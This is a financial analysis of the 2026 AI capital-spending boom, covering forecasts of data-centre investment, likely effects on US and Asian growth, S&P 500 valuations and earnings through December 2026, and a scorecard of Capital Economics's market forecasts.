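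The economist Nouriel Roubini is less worried about yields. Technology companies have earned higher returns than traditional ones for five years even though yields were rising. He thinks yields rose partly because technology companies borrowed to build data centers, which would make higher yields partly a sign of strong investment. But he concedes that a recent fall in bond prices hurt technology shares more than others.

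If Roubini is right about the cause, the build-out is making its own financing more expensive. Capital Economics warned in September that heavy long-term borrowing by AI companies could soon push up the term premium, the extra yield investors want for lending over a long period. Sharma's threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens between 4.9% and 5.1%. But the risk is worth taking seriously because AI companies are turning to lenders while the government is also borrowing heavily.

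### When might spending peak?

Redwood is more pessimistic about 2028 than most forecasters. Banks count different companies and different kinds of spending, so the year-to-year changes in the table are more comparable than the amounts.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, November | $800 billion | $1 trillion or more | down about 10% |
| Morgan Stanley | about $800 billion | $1.1 trillion | up 12% |
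| UBS, July | $673 billion | up 25% | up 6% |
| JPMorgan, November | just over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | almost flat from quarter to quarter early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs, November | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | not given |

Morgan Stanley's totals cover Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (FXStreet, 2026). The UBS figures come from *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (Colliander, 2026).

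Forecasters have greatly underestimated spending before. Advisor Perspectives found that companies' spending plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. But every 2028 forecast in the table shows spending growing far more slowly than in 2026. Suppliers' sales would fall under Redwood's forecast and grow slowly under Morgan Stanley's.

Whether AI spending looks ordinary or extreme depends on the historical precedent. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of US GDP in 2028, and considers this normal because investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5%. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, makes a narrower comparison with telecoms and fiber, where investment peaked at only 1.2% of GDP in 2000. He finds that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. The telecom boom ended badly at less than half the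 size of the AI boom, so Goldman's range is not very reassuring.

Redwood gives reasons why spending might not fall far. Hyperscalers will have to replace worn-out equipment, they benefit from scale, and they may keep investing because they expect the winner of the AI race to take most of the market. They could also spread the cuts over several years.

### Why Redwood expects no US recession

Redwood estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth over the past year. If investment stopped growing, that contribution would disappear. A 10% fall in investment would take a further 0.1% off GDP.

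A tenth of $1 trillion is $100 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. The effect on GDP is smaller than that because GDP measures what a country produces, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. When a hyperscaler cancels a $30,000 processor made in Taiwan, US investment and US imports both fall by about the same amount, and US GDP hardly changes because the lost production is there.

Redwood therefore expects much larger effects in Asia. She thinks economic growth in 2027 will be about three percentage points lower in Taiwan and one point lower in South Korea, with a further drag in 2028. Both economies would suffer even while AI investment was still rising, because their growth depends on how quickly orders increase.

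Falling share prices could do more damage in the United States. People spend more when their shares gain value, and Redwood estimates that the past year's rally added about 0.4% to GDP. She forecasts a selloff in 2027 and expects it to subtract about as much. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses the standard estimate that consumers cut spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce consumption by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Losing half of the $27 trillion that AI-related companies had gained by July would reduce consumption by almost 0.9% of GDP if Americans owned all the shares.

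If all the effects Redwood describes arrived in one year, they would cut growth by 1.2 percentage points, so an economy growing at 3% would still grow at 1.8%. Investment leveling off would account for 0.3 points and its fall for 0.1. The end of the boost from rising share prices would take off another 0.4 points, and lower spending caused by falling share prices would take off the remaining 0.4. Redwood also expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years, because businesses can keep using the data centers that already exist.

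Her colleague Stephen Brown adds that data centers take years to build, so developers would probably finish current projects even if they planned fewer new ones. Technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they would have fewer to lay off, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Neil Shearing, the firm's group chief economist, points out that US factories made more of the equipment during the dotcom boom, which left the economy more exposed when orders fell sharply.

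Joachim Klement, a strategist writing in The Jakarta Post (2026), is more pessimistic. He calculates that a fall of only 5% in US technology investment could lower GDP by up to one percentage point in the United States, Britain and the eurozone. Technology investment is a larger total than AI spending alone, but even allowing for that, his estimate makes GDP several times as sensitive to a fall in investment as Redwood's does. He also notes that technology investment fell by 18.6% over two years after the dotcom bubble burst. If AI investment fell by the same percentage, the drop would be nearly twice as large as the one Redwood forecasts.

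Redwood acknowledges that recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, including the dotcom boom, but says a fall in capital spending has generally not been enough to cause a recession. Slok, by contrast, blames the telecom collapse for the mild recession of 2001. The Economist says a mild recession is possible but sees less danger of a banking crisis like 2008's, because the largest technology companies still have strong profits and cash flow.

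Higgins considered a weaker economy a greater threat to AI companies' earnings than weak demand for AI. On Redwood's figures, an AI slowdown alone would be unlikely to weaken the US economy enough to pose that threat. But Redwood also warns that higher energy prices or a rising term premium could make AI investment harder to finance. Either could also hurt the rest of the economy, and chipmakers would then face weak AI demand and a weaker economy at the same time.

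## What markets and profits did after March 2026

On December 4, 2026, just over eight months after Higgins's note, the S&P 500 closed at 7,297. That was nearly 7% above its level at the start of the year and roughly 7% below its early October record. Expected earnings had risen much faster than prices, so investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit than when he wrote.

The table shows prices, valuations and earnings separately, using FactSet's P/E ratios and earnings per share. Figures marked "about" come from published percentages or from estimates between two dates.

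| Date | S&P 500 | Forward P/E | Expected earnings, next 12 months | Forecast for 2026 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | 6,891 | 23.1 | $299 | $305 |
| Late March 2026 | | 19.9 | | $320 |
| June 30 | about 7,500 | 20.4 | about $368 | $341 |
| October 23 | about 7,600 | 18.7 | about $406 | |
| November 5 | about 7,320 | 17.7 | about $414 | |
| November 20 | about 6,900 | about 16.5 | about $418 | |
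| December 4 | 7,297 | about 17.3 | about $423 | $367 |

(FactSet's 19.9 for late March is slightly higher than the 19.3 given earlier, which came from LSEG. The two firms collect their own estimates.)

The last two columns show different earnings forecasts. Expected earnings for the next 12 months rise partly because the forecast window moves forward. The forecast for 2026 always covers the same year, so it rises only when companies earn more than analysts expected or analysts become more optimistic. It rose by 15% from the end of March to early December.

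### From the spring recovery to the October record

The S&P 500 lost nearly 8% in the first month of the Iran war, but by mid-May it was up almost 9% for the year. Its forward P/E had fallen since January, van Doorn noted in *Stocks in this sector of the S&P 500 are getting more attractive*, but had risen since Higgins's note. Butters put it at 21.1 on May 21, up from 19.9 in late March, so investors were paying 6% more for each dollar of expected profit. By June 26 the ratio had fallen back to 20.1, Butters found.

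The index gained about 9.6% in the first half of the year and set another record in early July, according to FXStreet's *Wall Street just made its biggest earnings upgrade since 2021* (2026). But the Magnificent Seven lost roughly $2.3 trillion of market value in June alone, as investors doubted that the largest companies' AI spending would pay off and moved into the chip and memory companies receiving that money. In early July, chip shares fell too, even though Samsung reported strong earnings. Reuters' *Higher bar for corporate profit growth poses challenge for US stock market* (2026) suggested that this was possibly because forecasts had risen so far that good results no longer impressed investors.

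Different AI shares fell at different times, and these declines were barely visible in the index. It stood at about 7,660 on September 11, about 2% above its end-of-June level, and peaked at roughly 7,800 in early October.

The evidence supports Higgins on the narrow test he used in March. Technology stocks' valuation premium had collapsed, and there is little sign that it came back. In early July the hyperscalers' P/Es were at ten-year lows, in August Goldman found that the five largest companies had lost almost all of their premium, and by November 20 the forward P/Es of the Magnificent Seven had fallen further than the market's, according to Econbrowser. But the premium was a poor predictor of share prices. An investor who heard "the bubble has burst" in March and sold would have missed a rally to new records.

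### How good were the profits?

In early April, analysts expected the S&P 500's first-quarter earnings to rise 14.4% from a year earlier. Earnings actually rose 29.4%, the fastest growth in more than four years, Reuters reported.

Much of that surprise came from gains on stakes in other companies, which analysts rarely try to predict. Lamont's figures, given earlier, put first-quarter growth at 28% with those gains and 16% without them. FactSet's forecast at the end of March was 13.0%, so on Lamont's figures about 12 points of the 15-point surprise came from revalued stakes and three from ordinary business. Goldman, which left out large one-off gains, put growth at 18%, which would raise the contribution from ordinary business to five points. The quarter was good on either measure, but the growth that matters for future profits was not double what analysts had expected.

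The second quarter was more impressive. Analysts had expected earnings to grow 23.4%, and Goldman calculated that they grew 31% even without gains on equity stakes. The gap of nearly eight percentage points is approximate because the two figures come from different firms. The result is still the year's best evidence for the view that profits justify stock prices.

Not all of the profit growth came from AI. Analysts had expected second-quarter profits in the energy sector to rise by about 115% because the war had pushed up the price of oil. Higgins had warned in March that the war could hurt earnings by weakening the economy. Over the next two quarters, it raised the index's earnings more than it lowered them, because consumers kept spending and oil companies made large profits, though those profits may not last either.

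By mid-November, when 90.8% of companies had reported, S&P 500 third-quarter earnings were on track to grow 28.9%, according to *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth* (Prior, 2026). In April, analysts had expected 21.2% (FactSet, 2026). Profit margins were the second-highest in more than 15 years, according to another FactSet headline.

Yet total earnings were only 2.7% above what analysts were forecasting when companies reported, compared with an average of 7.5% over the previous five years, even though about 84% of companies beat their forecasts. If that margin held, it would be the narrowest since the end of 2022, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

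Yardeni Research warned in July that the first quarter might lead analysts to raise their forecasts for the rest of the year by too much. By the third quarter they had not quite done so, but the pleasant surprises that had lifted the market were becoming rarer.

Profit growth was also heavily concentrated. *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, based on FactSet's estimates, excluding Nvidia and Micron lowers the third-quarter growth rate from 29% to 20%. Ten companies, including Exxon Mobil and Chevron as well as AI companies, supplied two-thirds of the increase in profit, according to *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망* (정, 2026), a Korean account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Analysts expected the other companies' profits to grow by 10%.

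In mid-October, Nordqvist reported that the 493 companies outside the Magnificent Seven were on course to increase their earnings by 27.7%, almost as much as the whole index. Later in the earnings season their growth overtook that of the seven, according to FactSet. The 10% figure is still a better guide to how far the boom had spread, because the 493 include Micron. Its quarterly profit had risen more than tenfold, so the group's growth rate reflects memory prices more than the typical company's results.

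### The autumn sell-off

AI shares began to fall in October and dropped sharply on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% that day and closed at 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. MarketWatch called it the worst day for technology shares since 2020. The losses were concentrated among companies tied to building data centers, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

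The elections had given the Democrats control of Congress and several governorships. Many communities already opposed data centers because of rising electricity bills, and investors feared that the Democrats would regulate construction more strictly. Mehmet Beceren of the economic research firm Rosenberg Research said markets were pricing in a higher risk of a "sudden stop" in the AI build-out.

Chip shares fell hardest. The PHLX semiconductor index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). By November 20 the S&P 500 was in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a peak. *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026) reported a forecast that the index would climb 45% to 10,000, which implies it was then at about 6,900, some 12% below the October record.

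The S&P 500 then regained about 7% in two weeks before AI shares fell again on December 4. The index lost 1.5% that day. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% and closed at 24,187, slightly below its November 5 close. Nvidia dropped 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors were also worried about OpenAI's stalled revenue.

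Economic news was also poor. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that traders responded by betting on fewer interest rate increases in 2027. One month's figure proves little, and unemployment fell to 4%, though partly because people had left the workforce. But Higgins had considered a weaker economy the greater threat to AI companies' earnings, and there had been little sign of one until then.

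### Prices fell while forecasts rose

Between October 23 and December 4, the S&P 500 fell by about 4% while expected earnings rose by about 4%, so the forward P/E dropped by almost 8%. Nearly half of the rise in expected earnings was automatic, because the forecast period had moved six weeks further into 2027. Expected earnings would have risen slightly even without that shift, so the fall in price came entirely from the lower P/E.

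On November 20, 2026, the index was at almost exactly the same level as on October 29, 2025, just before technology's premium plunged. Over those 13 months, expected earnings grew by about 40%, but the P/E fell by 29%, which cancelled the whole gain. Roughly half of the growth in expected earnings came from higher forecasts for 2026. The rest came from the forecast window moving from mostly 2026 to mostly 2027.

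According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026), anyone calling the market expensive in early November was relying on "stale math". It cited a post by the investment commentator Charlie Bilello, who said expected earnings had risen 34% during 2026 while prices had risen only 7%. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes the 34% is reliable, and Berezin and Higgins question whether those earnings will last.

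The newest estimates show no collapse in earnings. Analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn $367.07 a share in 2026 and a record $427.70 in 2027, according to FactSet data in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). FactSet also reported that analysts had been raising their fourth-quarter forecasts during the autumn. It was the third quarter in a row in which they had raised forecasts, which they usually trim.

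Some of the increase since March in the profit forecast for 2026 seems to have come from revalued shareholdings. FXStreet's figures imply that companies earned about $274 a share in 2025, so $367 would be growth of 34%. That is closer to Goldman's 36% with gains on stakes than to its 30% without them. The forward P/E in December is mostly unaffected because it depends on profits in 2027, and analysts have little reason to include gains that haven't happened.

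So the sell-off was a fall in valuations. But it is hard to call it the bursting of a valuation bubble.

Little of any bubble remained by October, judging by the forward P/E. The S&P 500 had risen 13.3% for the year while its forward P/E had fallen 13.5%, according to Yardeni Research figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). From FactSet's starting point of 22.0, that fall gives a P/E of about 19, in line with the ten-year average of 19.1. The ratio then dropped from about average to low in the autumn decline.

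By CAPE, on the other hand, the bubble had been large and most of it remained. CAPE was above 40 in June. On December 4 the index was only about 3% below its end-of-June level, and ten-year average earnings had presumably risen only a little, so CAPE can't have fallen far.

### Why would investors pay less than usual?

Higher interest rates are one possible reason for a low P/E. Sharma had said the bubble might pop if the 10-year Treasury yield made a "decisive" break above 5%, and on December 4 it was only slightly above that, at 5.02%. Rates may explain why investors paid less for earnings throughout 2026, but they explain little of the drop in the autumn, because the yield was already 4.97% on September 11, when the S&P 500 was 5% higher.

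A simpler explanation is that investors didn't believe the forecasts. Jack Ablin of Cresset Capital, an investment firm, told Reuters as early as July that P/Es were falling partly because it was hard to see how much AI companies would earn. As a rough estimate, if investors were still willing to pay 23.1 times earnings they trusted, as in October 2025, an index level of 7,297 would imply earnings of about $316 a share, 25% less than analysts expected. In July, Berezin calculated that returning profit margins to their 2019 level would cut earnings by about 26%.

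The match is partly luck, and 23.1 was a high multiple. At the ten-year average of 19.1, the same price corresponds to earnings of $382, or 10% below the forecasts. A low P/E also doesn't have to mean that investors expect a particular level of profits, since frightened people sell even shares they think are cheap. But the pattern of the losses fits doubts about earnings better than a general loss of appetite for risk. Chip companies, whose profits depend most on the boom continuing, fell furthest. The triggers, opposition to data centers and weak revenue at a major customer, threatened future orders, while Nvidia's latest reported revenue had doubled.

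The autumn could therefore be the start of the bust that Berezin described, in which share prices fall before analysts cut their estimates. It could equally be a scare in the middle of a boom, like the one in March, and steady forecasts are consistent with either.

Analysts also tend to be too optimistic in ordinary years. Over the past 25 years, their start-of-year estimates of the S&P 500's earnings have been 5.9% too high on average, according to MarketWatch. An error of that size would leave 2027 earnings at about $404 a share and put the December 4 price at 18 times earnings, still below the ten-year average. The forecasts would have to be wrong by about a quarter for the December 4 price to be as high relative to 2027 earnings as the October 2025 price was relative to expected earnings.

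Barclays, the British bank, described what such an error might depend on. It thought three things had supported the US economy: consumers, company results and AI capital spending. MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026) reported that the first two were still holding up on November 19, but would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade really was unwinding. Barclays set a 2027 target of 8,700 for the S&P 500, so it evidently did not expect this to happen.

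### How Capital Economics's forecasts have done

Capital Economics, Higgins's firm, made several forecasts about the bubble with specific dates and numbers. In July it said on its podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, that it had been more optimistic than most about the AI rally for three years and had been proved right. That was reasonable at the time, since the S&P 500 was at a record high. Its forecasts of when the rally would end have been less accurate.

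| Made in | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | bubble bursts during the year | |
| February 2026 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| June 2026, repeated in September | 8,250 | 6,500 |
| November 2026 | | 12% below the early-November level, or about 6,500 |

The firm raised its target for the end of 2026 from 8,000 to 8,250 in June, after a strong spring, but both targets now look too high. With 18 trading days left after December 4, the index would have to rise by almost 10% to reach 8,000 and by 13% to reach 8,250. Even at its October peak, it was about 200 points short of 8,000.

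The forecast from 2024 is harder to judge. The S&P 500 was still up for the year in early December, so the bubble had not burst in the sense of a market-wide crash. Higgins's March claim would have supported the forecast's timing, because by his valuation test the burst was complete by the spring of 2026. The firm never made that argument, and in September it denied that lower relative valuations meant the bubble had burst. By then its "best guess", according to CBS News, was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027, with the S&P 500 falling at least 20% that year. The autumn decline of about 12% was well short of that.

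But if the index peaked in early October, the bubble began to burst in 2026, as the firm forecast in 2024 before wrongly moving the date later. The index would have to rise about 7% from its December 4 level to pass its October record and show that the later date was right.

Its September remark that the rally had "a bit further to go" was only just accurate, as the index gained about 2% from September 11 to the peak.

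In November the firm stopped predicting a final surge but left its end point for the index about the same. Ma reported that Redwood forecast a further 12% fall by the end of 2027, which would leave the index 17% below its October peak. That works out at close to 6,500, the figure Reilly had repeated in September, and is 11% below the December 4 close. On November 20 the index was only about 6% above that level, so it came close to completing a fall that the firm expected to take more than a year, and then rose again.

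Redwood also predicted much larger losses in indices with a lot of technology shares, and so far that has been true. On December 4 the S&P 500 was about 7% below its record, and the Nasdaq was between 12% and 13% below its own. Her figure for the end of 2027 can't be judged yet, but it is bold, since Barclays's target of 8,700 is a third higher.
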